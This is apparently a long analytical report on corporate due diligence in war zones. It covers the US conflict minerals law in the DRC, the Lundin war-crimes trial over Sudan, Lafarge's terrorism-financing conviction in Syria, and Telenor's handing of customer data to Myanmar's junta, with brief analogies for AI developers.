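Around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines the picture is less bleak. Rockmore and colleagues found no significant overall effect there. When they sorted territories by their number of such mines, violence was lower in those with the fewest and those with the most. (Their text describes these two results as increases, but their table shows decreases, as GAO's report does.)

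A 2024 study by Bok Baik and three co-authors was much more favourable. It found that conflicts in the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours fell by about 35 per cent relative to other regions once companies had to file reports, although it also found more conflict around gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues object that the study's data begin in 2010, so it only compares years after the law with each other. That is a serious flaw in a test of the whole policy. It matters less for judging whether conflict fell between the boycott years and the reporting years, and it may have fallen.

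### Was the law to blame?

The SEC's staff criticized GAO's analysis in a letter printed with GAO's report. They pointed out that GAO measured the law's effect from July 2010, before any company had disclosed anything. The law also covered all of eastern DRC, so there was no unaffected territory to use as a comparison. Armed groups and mines were concentrated in the targeted territories, which might have become more violent anyway. The staff listed other possible causes of the violence, including Kabila's mining ban and a rebellion in 2012 and 2013 by M23, an armed group that GAO says Rwanda allegedly supports.

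GAO replied that companies and governments reacted as soon as the law passed, and that the ban and the boycott were part of the law's effect. It noted that violence had followed similar trends in both groups of territories before 2010. It also said that if fighting or miners had spilled over into the comparison territories, the true increase would be larger than the estimate. Even so, GAO softened its wording and now describes an association rather than a cause.

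The mining ban is the hardest problem for these studies. Of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues count as targeted, 22 are there because Kabila's ban covered them, so the areas where the law applied most strongly are largely the areas under the ban. GAO treats the ban as a response to the law, but Stoop and colleagues report that some scholars think Kabila's government wanted to bring unlicensed miners under control. If so, the studies attribute to the US law the harm from a ban that his government might have imposed anyway.

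M23 is a weaker alternative explanation for the rise in violence than the SEC's staff suggest. They describe its first rebellion as concentrated around the city of Goma. GAO lists no artisanal gold mines in Goma or in neighbouring Nyiragongo and Rutshuru, so fighting there cannot directly explain why violence rose most where there was most gold. The fighting may have contributed to this pattern indirectly, by drawing soldiers away from other areas.

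Chang and Christensen used newer data and two ways of identifying gold areas, and found no significant change in conflict when the law passed, which adds to the doubt that the law made the war worse. That claim is plausible but unproven, and there is much less support for the claim that the law made eastern DRC more peaceful.

### What happened around certified mines

Chang and Christensen mainly study what happened when inspectors reached individual gold mines. In 2011 the governments of the region set up a scheme to certify mines as free of conflict, so that their minerals could be exported legally. Officials choose which mines to inspect. Each year inspectors visit only about 2 per cent of the known mines for the first time, and they return to those mines annually. A certified mine can sell its minerals for more than smugglers pay.

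Over the three years after a first inspection, the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31 per cent. It rose by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres away and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75 kilometres away. Across the whole area within 75 kilometres of the mine, it barely changed.

Chang and Christensen think the armed groups were responding to the inspections. Inspectors can spot looting more easily than discreet taxation, and a certified mine earns more money for a group to tax. A group therefore has good reason to keep the peace at the certified mine, and it moves its men there from other places, which become less safe. Chang and Christensen found no sign that officials chose individual mines by recent trends in violence. For selection to explain the pattern, officials would have had to pick mines that were about to become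 calmer and also predict where the fighting would move.

Judging due diligence only by conditions at the certified mine can therefore be misleading. An inspector who visited only that mine would have recorded a success, and a company that bought from it could honestly have reported one. The damage occurred an hour or two away by road, at mines in which neither had any interest. A conflict analysis is meant to catch such effects.

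### The case for the law

Defenders of section 1502 point to tin, tantalum and tungsten, where tracing works better than it does for gold. The US State Department reported in 2017 that due diligence and tracing had reduced the presence of armed groups around these mines. UN investigators later agreed that the groups had fewer chances to profit from them as tracing spread. One tracing organisation identified 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious, giving buyers warnings they would not otherwise have received. Some manufacturers used smelter audits to drop the worst suppliers. Companies also began to map their supply chains, and a few now investigate cobalt, which the law does not cover.

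The Congolese government has supported the law too. Its officials told the US Agency for International Development that the law had cut armed groups' illegal income and raised the state's revenue. The Enough Project, an advocacy group that had lobbied for the law, claimed that armed groups' profits from the three metals fell by 65 per cent within about two years. Both have reason to present the law as a success, but the decline they describe is consistent with what the UN investigators reported.

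But less money from tin did not necessarily mean less violence. Armed groups turned to charcoal, cannabis, palm oil and roadblocks. In 2022 M23 was earning an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods across a single border crossing into Uganda. In a 2020 study of mining communities, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel more secure. Some mines also became safer because industrial companies took them over and brought in guards, which is a different policy from due diligence and leaves different people worse off.

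Most gold was traded outside the system. In 2021 the non-governmental organisation IMPACT estimated that exporting artisanal gold legally cost 12 or 19 per cent of its value, depending on the province. Smugglers could avoid those costs, and most of the gold went to Dubai through neighbouring countries.

Several experts told GAO they would not have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, because the war is also about land, ethnic tension, corruption and the ambitions of neighbouring states. Christensen takes a similar view in an article from Chicago Booth, where he teaches, and traces the conflict to refugees from Rwanda, disputes over citizenship and land, and a failure to share power. This is a fair defence of the companies, which could not have settled any of those disputes, but a weaker defence of the law, because Congress had presented it as a way to promote peace.

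### Since M23 returned

M23 took up arms again in November 2021. In December 2023 UN investigators reported that due diligence on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province, with armed groups interfering widely in the mines. The tracing schemes had taken more than a decade to build, but they stopped working there once the territory was lost. In June 2024 armed groups including M23 still controlled the mineral trade in the territory, and some of the ore was going to Rwanda, which had recorded a 50 per cent rise in tantalum exports in 2023.

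In May 2024, an industry association warned smelters about the danger and noted that international guidelines call for disengagement when there is any reasonable risk of supporting armed groups. That advice seems reasonable for a mine that M23 controls, but applying it to the whole region would repeat the boycott of 2011.

The war then grew worse. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo*, an opinion article critical of the law, reported in March 2025 that thousands of people had died in the fighting since January. The US government has since put more effort into a deal between governments. According to Just Security, the Trump administration helped the DRC and Rwanda negotiate an economic framework that arose partly from US interest in access to minerals.

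Section 1502 remains in force, and companies had until 1 June 2026 to file their reports for 2025. But Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* describes the rules as being at a "practical standstill", with no notable change since the SEC staff's statement of April 2017. Congress made 2024 the last year in which GAO had to assess whether the law was working.

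## What happened to oil and cement companies that kept operating in wars?

Prosecutors have not pursued most companies that kept operating in wars, but cases involving two European companies have reached criminal courts. In April 2026, a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism in Syria. In February 2027, a Stockholm court is due to rule on whether two former executives of Lundin Oil aided war crimes in Sudan.

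An oil company cannot move its well the way a phone maker can switch tantalum suppliers. If it stays through a war, it needs armed protection, so much of its due diligence concerns who provides that protection and what they do to the villages around the site.

### The Voluntary Principles

The main standard on this subject is the *Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, which the US and British governments, oil and mining companies, and non-governmental organizations agreed on in 2000. All three groups are members of the initiative.

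A member company starts with a risk assessment. It considers the threats to its staff and property, the potential for violence, and the causes of any local conflict. It checks the human rights records of the army, police, paramilitaries and private guards in the area, and whether the courts can hold them to account. If it plans to give any of these forces equipment, it should also consider how they might misuse it.

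A company cannot command the soldiers a government sends to guard its site, although the government may expect it to pay some of the cost. Under the principles, the company should therefore use its influence to press for a deployment in proportion to the threat and ask that nobody credibly implicated in abuses serve at the site. If it hears a credible allegation of abuse, it should record it, report it to the host government and, where appropriate, urge an investigation, though this is not much use when the government ordered the abuse.

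The company has more control over private guards, because it can write the principles into the contract. It should vet the security firm, limit it to defensive work, investigate complaints, and end the contract if necessary.

The sanctions are weak. Members report on their efforts each year and may question one another's performance. The initiative can suspend or expel a member, but it cannot fine anyone or compensate a victim. Only a member can start its complaints procedure, so a villager beaten by guards would need a member to take up the case. Under the membership rules, a failure to follow the principles cannot be used to support a legal claim against a member. Prosecutors never agreed to that rule, but it shows how little the companies were willing to risk by joining.

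### The case against Lundin

In 1997 Lundin Oil signed a contract with Sudan's government to explore Block 5A, a large area in what is now South Sudan. The government was fighting a rebel army, the SPLA, and militias often switched sides. The company sold its interest in 2003.

Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin, Lundin Energy's former chairman, and Alexandre Schneiter, its former chief executive, in November 2021. The charges cover 1999 to 2003 for Lundin and 2000 to 2003 for Schneiter, according to Lundin Energy's *Swedish Prosecution Authority brings charges in relation to Company's past operations* (2021). Prosecutors allege that Sudanese troops and allied militias bombed and burned villages and drove out the inhabitants to secure land for oil, and that the two men's decisions helped them do it. Neither man is accused of ordering an attack.

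According to Justice Info's article *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*, attackers killed guards at Lundin's rig at Thar Jath in May 1999. The prosecutors say the army's arrival in the block had provoked the attack, and that Lundin then demanded that the army secure a 50-kilometre radius around its operations. That area is nearly 7,900 square kilometres, much of it outside government control, and the prosecutors argue that the army could only have secured it by going on the offensive.

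The company later agreed to finance an all-weather road across land the army did not hold, and an annex to the agreement made the army responsible for security. One prosecutor, Karolina Wieslander, told the court that the crime was complete when Ian Lundin signed. Schneiter planned seismic surveys, which use shock waves to look for oil underground, in places the army would first have to capture.

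The advocacy group Civil Rights Defenders monitored the trial. Its summary of the prosecution's closing arguments, *Report 76* (2026), describes a company with many parts of a due diligence process. The company had security advisers and, from 1999, a corporate social responsibility consultant who received reports of bombing and fighting. But it depended on government-run guards for protection and much of its information, and its staff rarely travelled beyond their work sites. When charities reported attacks on civilians, the prosecutors say, the company concentrated on countering the publicity and reassuring shareholders. In late 2001, internal reports mentioned displacement and the "cleansing" of areas, but planning for the surveys continued.

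### Lundin's defence

Both men deny the charges. *Lundin's defence makes their case*, also from Justice Info, reports that Ian Lundin's lawyers found the 50-kilometre zone mentioned in only one weekly report. They say it described the conditions that contractors and security staff had set for working there safely, and that there is no evidence that anyone passed it on to the government. They also say the army arrived almost two days after the killings at the rig, to protect the equipment. They add that the contract was standard, that no UN, EU or Swedish sanctions covered Sudanese oil, and that Lundin's partners shared in the decisions.

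The lawyers also argue that the company needed peace because violence repeatedly stopped its work. Local groups had fought before it arrived and went on fighting after it left. These points help the defence less than they seem to, because a company that prefers peace can still ask an army to clear the land when fighting breaks out.

The objection about causation is stronger. To prove that the men aided a crime, the prosecutors have to trace a request by the company through officials in Khartoum and commanders to the soldiers or militiamen who attacked a village. *Schneiter's defence* describes a diagram his lawyers showed the court, with every link marked as lacking evidence. The lawyers ridiculed the idea that three green lines on a map, shown at a meeting in Khartoum, could have set off military offensives. The prosecutors answer that the men assisted senior figures in the regime and did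 not need to reach individual soldiers. Schneiter's lawyers reply that humanitarian law punishes particular attacks, and that the indictment describes a general campaign without establishing the facts of each attack.

The Stockholm District Court has not yet ruled. The trial ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026, and judgment was due on 3 December. In October the court postponed it to 17 February 2027 because the judges needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan postponed*, 2026). The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin, the longest fixed term available, and six for Schneiter. The company, now a renewable energy business, expects a full acquittal. It describes its conduct in Sudan as responsible and "a positive force for development" (Orrön Energy, *Stockholm District Court proceedings have concluded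 in the legacy Sudan legal case*, 2026).

### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary ran a cement plant at Jalabiya, in northern Syria, which opened in 2010, a year before the civil war began. In 2012 Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff and left Syrian employees to run the plant. Islamic State captured it on 19 September 2014.

By then the subsidiary had paid €5,593,897 to Islamic State and two other armed groups, Jabhat al-Nusra and Ahrar al-Sham, mostly in 2013 and 2014. The figure comes from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's summary of its judgment, *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026). It includes "security" payments for letting staff and trucks through, fees to go-betweens, tolls that customers paid, and purchases from suppliers the groups controlled.

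On 13 April 2026 the court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It also convicted the company and some of the managers of breaching international sanctions. It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five. One former head of the subsidiary received five years, and another received three years, two of which were suspended. Two security managers and two Syrian go-betweens received terms of between 18 months and seven years.

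The defendants said that the armed groups had extorted the money, but the judges found no sign of this in the company's emails. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), they also noted that Lafarge got cleared roads, passes for its staff, raw materials and relief from Turkish competitors in return. The judges thought the company could have shut the plant when the groups asked for money.

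Lafarge also argued that it had stayed for the sake of its employees, which the presiding judge called a pretext. Former employees described in court snipers, kidnappings, and threats of dismissal if they did not come to work. The employees got no compensation. The court refused to admit about 190 of them as parties because, under French law, financing terrorism harms only the public interest.

The defence also argued that the parent company, Lafarge, was not responsible for its subsidiary. According to *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026), the court rejected this argument because Lafarge controlled the subsidiary's strategy and finances, and one executive had called the subsidiary a "paper structure". (Kiefer and Lavite work for Sherpa and ECCHR, which brought the complaint with former employees.) Oil and mining companies also commonly work through local subsidiaries. The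 Lundin prosecutors make a similar argument about decisions taken at the head office in Geneva.

The convictions are not final because Lafarge and all eight people appealed, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). On 26 May an appeal court, the Cour d'appel de Paris, ordered the release of Lafont and Herrault under supervision until their new trial, explaining in *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026) that supervision was enough to ensure they attended. A separate investigation into whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity was still open at the time of the April judgment.

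Lafarge had already admitted much of this when it pleaded guilty in the United States on 18 October 2022. The plea covered support for both Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra, according to the US Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* (2022). Lafarge also acknowledged a revenue-sharing agreement with Islamic State.

A mine or an oil field would have had the same problem as Lafarge's cement plant. Each is an expensive site that the owner cannot move, and each needs fuel, supplies and workers to get past whoever controls the roads. The French offence does not depend on the industry. The payments were also linked more directly to extraction. ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying they had been essential in helping Islamic State gain control of Syria's natural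 resources.

### Knowledge or purpose

A manager who helps someone commit a crime may want it to happen. More often he knows it will happen but wants something else, such as oil, or he sees a risk that it will happen and does not care. Courts disagree about which of these states of mind is enough to make him guilty.

The strictest test requires that the accused acted with the purpose of helping the crime happen. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In 2009 a US appeals court required purpose when it rejected a civil suit against Talisman, a Canadian oil company that also operated in Sudan. Under this test, a company that only wants to sell oil or cement will usually escape liability, even if it knows a great deal about the crimes.

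The judges in the Lafarge case accepted that the defendants did not share the groups' ideology, but held that it was enough that they knew where the money was going and what sort of organizations would spend it. The law firm Gide, in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), objects that this reduces the mental element of the offence to nothing. Gide is right that the test gives no weight to motive, but the objection is exaggerated, since a manager who honestly believed he was paying an ordinary haulage firm would lack the necessary knowledge. In the investigation into crimes against humanity in the same affair, France's highest criminal court ruled in 2021 that an accomplice must know of the crimes but need not share the aim behind them.

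The prosecutors in Stockholm allege only reckless intent, an even lower threshold. Under Swedish law, this means that a person was aware of a risk and indifferent to whether the harm occurred. Lundin's lawyers say this would require everyone at the company to have changed overnight from wanting good relations with local people to accepting their deaths. But recklessness does not require dislike of the victims, and an executive could have been fond of the villagers and still have decided that the road mattered more than their safety.

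### Do due diligence records protect a company?

Human rights due diligence produces a written record of what a company knew, and when. Where the law requires only knowledge or recklessness, this record may be the evidence a prosecutor needs. In Stockholm the prosecutors cited due diligence and risk assessments from before the 1997 contract as evidence that Lundin's executives understood what kind of government they were dealing with. In the Lafarge case in Paris, the judges relied on internal documents and emails. Lafarge's two security managers were responsible for identifying the armed forces present, which is part of any conflict analysis, but they also advised on the payments and made sure they went through.

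In a well-known war, a cautious lawyer would be wrong to advise a company not to look too closely, because both prosecutions also used public information. The presiding judge in Paris said that nobody could have been unaware of Islamic State's atrocities. The Lundin prosecutors pointed to reports by the United Nations, charities and journalists, and to Talisman's security reports, which were more detailed than Lundin's own. Gide tells its clients to take more notice of press articles and campaigners' warnings, since a few articles led to the Lafarge case.

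The advice is harder to dismiss when the abuse is little known. Under UN guidance on business and human rights, a company may be responsible for what it should have known, but the prosecutors in Stockholm have to prove that the two men were aware of the risk. If a company in a little-reported conflict asked no questions, prosecutors might have little evidence of what it knew. An AI developer that records warnings about a military customer faces the same dilemma, because those records could later be used to show that it knew of the risk.

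Records can also help the defence. Lundin's lawyers used internal documents to show that the company evacuated its camps when fighting broke out and regarded peace as a condition for working. How a warning affects the case depends mostly on what the company did next. According to the prosecutors, Keith Hill, who managed the Sudan project, advised against building the road through one area if that would require as many soldiers as internal reports suggested. The company went ahead, and the prosecutors cite his advice as evidence that it knew the risk. If it had dropped the road, the advice would have been excellent evidence of its good faith.

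### How large are the penalties, and how late?

The Paris court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, which was the maximum and about a fifth of what the company had paid the armed groups. Lafarge and four of its former executives must also pay €4.57 million between them for breaching sanctions. Even if the company paid all of that, its fines would total about €5.7 million, barely more than it had paid the armed groups. The group's shares opened 0.7 per cent higher the next day, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026).

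The American penalty was far larger. OCCRP's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Financing ISIS, Agrees to Pay $778M Fine* (2022) reports that Lafarge agreed to pay $778 million in fines and forfeiture, while the plant had cost about $680 million to develop. Risking more than the value of a plant could well persuade a board to close it. The French fines were too small to do that, though six years in prison might influence a chief executive.

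In Sweden the maximum corporate fine in the case is SEK 3 million. That is 0.4 per cent of the SEK 729 million profit that the company, for a time called Lundin Petroleum, reported on the 2003 sale of Block 5A. The more serious threat is forfeiture of what the company gained from the alleged crimes. The prosecutors first put this gain at SEK 3.28 billion, lowered it to SEK 1.39 billion when they brought charges, and raised it to SEK 2.38 billion in 2023. In *The Swedish Prosecutor's claim for forfeiture of economic benefits* (2023) the company argues that three figures so far apart discredit the method. They do show how uncertain it is to calculate what an old profit is worth today. The defence has so far cost SEK 819 million, which the company wants the state to reimburse if it wins.

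The Swedish investigation began in 2010. Karpmyr (2026), in *Lundin-domen skjuts fram*, counts 253 days of hearings and more than 80,000 pages of investigation records. The judgment will come more than 23 years after the last of the alleged crimes, and either side may appeal. Many of the 32 Sudanese plaintiffs who testified were children when the alleged crimes took place, and the two sides spent much of the trial arguing about what people could still remember.

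The French case moved faster, but the conviction still came eleven and a half years after Lafarge lost the plant. The case began when a Syrian news site, Zaman al-Wasl, published details of the payments in February 2016. *Le Monde* followed in June, and Sherpa, ECCHR and eleven former employees filed their complaint in November. The court said the crimes would probably never have come to light without the journalists and campaigners.

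## How have telecoms companies handled conflict, shutdowns and surveillance demands?

Telecoms companies have found it hard to refuse a government that controls their licence and the safety of their staff. The best-documented case is Telenor, a majority state-owned Norwegian phone company. Telenor studied the human rights risks in Myanmar before it entered the country, but after the army seized power in 2021, the company complied with every request the army made for customers' stored data.

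Phone networks are a closer precedent for AI than mines or cement plants, because a government can use the product against its users. A network records whom its customers call and where they are, and a hosted AI model may record what its users ask, which can be just as revealing.

### Telenor enters Myanmar

Telenor won a licence to operate in Myanmar in 2013, when the country was moving away from military rule, and launched its service in September 2014. Telenor says it came to serve more than 18 million people. Before entering Myanmar, it commissioned several outside assessments, including one from the consultancy BSR. Telenor (2025) quotes BSR's conclusion that the country was "on a positive trajectory" towards reform. The Norwegian government was also optimistic and encouraged companies to invest.

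Telenor recognized early the danger of "lawful intercept" equipment, which lets the authorities listen to calls and track phones in real time. Governments commonly require phone companies to install it. During the bidding, Myanmar's government promised legal safeguards, such as requiring court orders, and Telenor refused to activate interception until those safeguards existed. They never did, and Telenor never activated it, but it did buy, install and test the equipment, leaving it ready for use.

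In its *Final Statement* (2025), Norway's National Contact Point (NCP), the government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines, found Telenor's efforts before the coup commendable in many ways. The company had published its risks, written human rights terms into suppliers' contracts and lobbied for better surveillance law.

In Myanmar Now's *Norwegian exoneration of Telenor in tower massacre indefensible, Rohingya survivors say*, survivors from the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, describe soldiers shooting fleeing villagers from a Telenor tower in August 2017. In an earlier case, the NCP had found that Telenor's due diligence failed to address the risks to the Rohingya. A conflict analysis might have covered the ways an army could use a tall structure in a contested village.

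The other was the army's return to full power. The army had never really given up control, and its demands on Telenor were growing. Telenor received 9 requests for historical customer data in 2014 and 97 in 2020. In January 2021, the consultancy Article One warned in a new assessment that demands had become more severe over the previous year. They included internet shutdowns in two states, the blocking of independent media, and real-time interception. The coup came on 1 February, before Telenor had acted on the findings.

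### The junta's demands

At about two in the morning on the day of the coup, armed men forced their way into Telenor's data centres and ransacked the one in Mandalay. Telenor set up a crisis committee, which decided in early March that its first priority was staff safety, followed by keeping the network running, being as open as possible about the army's orders, and safeguarding the operations. The NCP observed that these priorities did not include customers' safety.

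The third priority had already largely failed. Telenor stopped publishing the junta's orders on 14 February, after learning that further disclosure could have serious consequences for its employees. It also blocked websites, social media and internet addresses on the junta's orders, as Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*. When the junta cut off mobile internet, Telenor offered its customers cheaper calls and text messages.

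The requests for historical data did the most direct damage. These records contain names, addresses, call logs and locations, but not what people said. Telenor had a procedure for referring risky requests to senior managers. It met 86 per cent of requests in 2019 and all of them after the coup. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that the junta received data on about 1,300 customers, nearly 500 of whom risked arrest as a result.

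Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA* describes how Myanmar's army asked Telenor Myanmar on 31 October 2021 for the call logs of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. An internal assessment concluded that handing them over would probably lead to his arrest. Telenor Myanmar told its parent company it would comply, and did. The army arrested him on 18 November, and a closed court sentenced him to death in January 2022. In July his widow read in a newspaper that the authorities had hanged him.

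In September 2021, Myanmar's army asked Telenor Myanmar for data on Aung Thu, an imprisoned activist. The authorities had dropped the case against him and were about to release him. Telenor Myanmar consulted its parent company and complied. Police rearrested Aung Thu at the prison gate on 17 October, and a court sentenced him to five years on terrorism charges.

Nobody has shown that Telenor's data decided either man's fate. The army could also get information from other phone companies, banks, apps and informers. The NCP thought it probable that Telenor's records had been "part of a puzzle" in some cases, but it did not investigate individual cases. The internal assessments are more damaging to Telenor than the evidence of causation, because they suggest that the company understood the danger to particular people and went ahead.

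### Telenor's defence

Telenor argues that it had no real choice because employees who disobeyed risked prison, torture or the death penalty. It told local staff not to oppose an order if they felt in danger. In Myanmar Now's *Myanmar clients sue Norway’s Telenor for giving data to junta*, the company calls any misuse of the data "terrible" but holds the military solely responsible for how it treats its own people.

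The danger to employees was real, and neither the NCP nor the Norwegian police dispute it. Employees have human rights too, and an executive in Oslo should not make a clerk in Yangon risk their life.

But the NCP doubted that the risk to staff always outweighed every other risk. It found that a company should weigh the danger to each group case by case, and that always putting employees first breached the OECD Guidelines. Telenor gave the NCP no evidence that it had looked for ways to protect the customers whose data the army wanted.

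Telenor's refusal to activate interception shows that it could sometimes resist. It held out for more than a year under heavy pressure, and the junta stopped key foreign staff from leaving the country. But senior managers led that refusal, and they could cite 2018 European Union and Norwegian sanctions that restricted interception equipment for Myanmar. A local employee handling a single data request had much less protection. Telenor has admitted that it would probably have turned interception on if the junta had threatened its employees.

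### The sale to M1 Group

The junta's orders to activate interception convinced Telenor that it had to leave Myanmar. It considered surrendering its licence, abandoning the network or selling the business. The army wanted a sale, and Telenor thought it would not accept the licence back. If Telenor abandoned the network, its 734 employees there might face retaliation, its foreign staff would not get out, and customers would lose their service.

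On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that it was selling its Myanmar subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor says it lost heavily on the deal and that the subsidiary had more cash in its Myanmar bank accounts than M1 paid. It defended the sale partly by arguing that Myanmar would keep a fourth phone company independent of the military.

That argument no longer held by November, when it was public knowledge that the junta would require M1 to take a local partner as majority owner. The partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a group known for its close ties to the military. Telenor ran an integrity check on the group but had no contact with it. The sale was completed on 25 March 2022 and gave the buyers the customer data and the interception equipment.

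Telenor maintains that the sale did not change the risk to customers' privacy, because any owner would have had to obey the junta. The NCP agreed that any owner would probably have had to comply, but a majority owner close to the junta might also help it willingly, and would certainly have little interest in protecting dissidents. The NCP concluded that the news about the partner should have prompted a thorough new assessment, and that an integrity check was not enough. The only human rights assessment Telenor gave the NCP covered abandonment and insolvency, not the sale.

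### What was still open to Telenor?

Once the data and the equipment were in the country, Telenor's remaining options were mostly poor.

Deleting the data was the obvious option, and many people urged Telenor to do it. Telenor kept the records in digital form and on physical tapes, in places under martial law. It says that deletion would have taken a long time, that the army would probably have noticed before the work was finished, and that employees could have faced execution without trial. The NCP lacked the information to check this because Telenor would not share its security assessments with the complainants. The account is plausible, but Telenor was partly responsible for the problem, since it had chosen how much data to store and where, as far as the law allowed.

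SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that represented 474 Myanmar civil society groups, thought Telenor could have sold the towers and other equipment without the customer records. SOMO's *Complainants’ responses to NCP questions for final statement* (2025) also suggests encrypting or anonymising the data before the transfer, or remaining in Myanmar as a dormant company until the law allowed deletion. Telenor replied that the business could not keep running without its data systems. A junta that wanted the records would also have had strong reason to block a sale that left them out.

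Telenor could have asked more of the buyer. Its contract contained no human rights terms, and M1 said only that it aimed to continue Telenor's human rights work. The NCP thought Telenor should at least have required specific policies and procedures. Adding such terms would have been easy, but Telenor would probably have been unable to enforce them against a company controlled by allies of the junta.

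Warning customers was probably the best option left. The NCP found no sign that Telenor had told them, before or after the coup, how to protect themselves from the misuse of their records. Telenor points out that it taught people to use the internet safely, but the NCP found those programmes too general. A warning in 2021 couldn't have erased old call logs, but activists who knew what the logs contained could have changed phones, moved house or left the country. Zeya Thaw was arrested eighteen days after the army requested his records.

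Tipping off a particular customer might have got a Telenor employee killed, and the junta had forbidden the company to publicize the junta's requests. The NCP answered that a company can usually communicate confidentially in a conflict if it already has relationships with the people at risk. Telenor held at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in 2021, but the NCP had no specific information that Telenor consulted the people directly affected.

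### Leverage before entry and at exit

Nearly all of Telenor's better options required earlier action. The NCP concluded that the company could probably have protected more people in 2021 if it had planned for a return to military rule, preferably before it entered the country. It could have stored less data, prepared to evacuate staff, taught customers about surveillance, and worked with other companies to build influence over the army. SOMO also thinks a company should consider its leverage when deciding whether to enter a difficult market.

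Telenor had the most leverage before 2014, when Myanmar wanted foreign investors and Telenor had nothing there to lose, and it obtained the promise of legal safeguards in that period. Once it had built a national network and hired hundreds of people, leaving became expensive, although it could still refuse to activate interception. After the coup, the army controlled the exits, the data centres and the approval of any sale. Telenor told the NCP that a coup leaves a departing company with little or no leverage.

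However, a government's early promise offers little protection if that government can fall, so a company has to use its early leverage to secure protections that will survive a coup. A new regime cannot seize data the company never collected or interception equipment it never imported. An AI developer faces comparable decisions about whether to keep users' conversations, whether to store them in the country, and whether to employ people there whom the government could threaten.

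This is uncertain. The NCP wrote only that Telenor's options had "most likely" been narrower than they could have been, and Telenor's own review found it unclear how much it would have helped to plan an exit earlier. Telenor might also have lost the licence if it had made tougher demands in 2013, and a less scrupulous rival could have taken its place. But if a company would lose a contract by asking for basic protections, it at least learns something about its prospective partner by asking.

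Telenor (2025) now accepts that companies should plan a responsible exit before they enter unstable markets, but objects that this became a formal part of international standards only in 2022 or 2023, after Telenor had left. The NCP did not decide whether the Guidelines had strictly required such a plan at the time, but it found the lack of one "striking in hindsight", given how well everyone knew the army.

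### The complaint and the court cases

SOMO filed its complaint on 27 July 2021, less than three weeks after Telenor announced the sale, when there was still time to change the terms. The NCP accepted it in September and stressed the urgency. In December the complainants asked for an assurance that Telenor would not transfer user data while the case was open. But Telenor asked to postpone formal mediation for the safety of its staff, and the two sides first met in June 2022, almost three months after the buyers had taken over the data.

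The mediation led Telenor to acknowledge that all its exit options had carried severe risks to customers, and to pay for an independent study of digital surveillance in Myanmar. The two sides also agreed to explore a fund to help people endangered by their digital records. SOMO proposed that Telenor contribute $180 million, or $10 for each former customer. Telenor thought the fund should only raise awareness of digital risks, and the talks collapsed in 2024.

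The NCP published its findings on 11 December 2025, more than four years after the complaint. It concluded that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity of the risks, and recommended that the company help design and finance the fund. It did not decide whether Telenor had contributed to the harm or was only linked to it, and it has no power to order compensation.

On 8 April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of the customers whose data the company had shared. Zeya Thaw's widow, Thazin Nyunt Aung, is the public face of the case. The claim covers at least 1,253 customers and comes to about 125 million kroner, or roughly €9,000 each. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) explains that it is an opt-out action, so affected customers are included unless they withdraw. This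 suits people who might be afraid to put their names to a lawsuit.

In September the district court allowed the class action to proceed. Telenor appealed in October, arguing that the case does not meet the legal conditions for a class action. No court has yet considered whether the company owes anyone money.

The criminal investigation into Telenor started slowly but has moved quickly since the summer. Norway's security service found no reasonable basis to investigate alleged sanctions breaches, but prosecutors sent the case back to it. On 15 September 2026 police searched Telenor's headquarters. They charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity and with breaking sanctions, which makes it a formal suspect but does not yet mean a trial. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) reports that the sanctions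 charge concerns surveillance equipment that Telenor transferred to the buyers without seeking the foreign ministry's permission.

The police have charged no individuals. According to *Authorities raid Telenor offices* (Norway's News in English, 2026), the police lawyer Espen Hjelmeland Hanken accepts that Telenor was in an extremely demanding situation, but says the threshold for a defence of necessity is very high in such a serious case. If the case reaches a court, judges may have to decide how much danger to its own staff excuses a company for endangering its customers, a question the due diligence guidance has never clearly answered. Both cases were still open in late November, according to Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar*.

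### Ericsson and MTN

In Iraq, Islamic State controlled some of the roads used by contractors for Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment. In February 2022, journalists were about to publish a leaked internal investigation by the company. Ericsson then acknowledged that it had found payments to intermediaries and the use of routes that avoided Iraqi customs, at a time when terrorist organizations held some of the territory. Its investigators could not determine who ultimately received the money, and they did not find that any Ericsson employee had been directly involved in financing terrorism.

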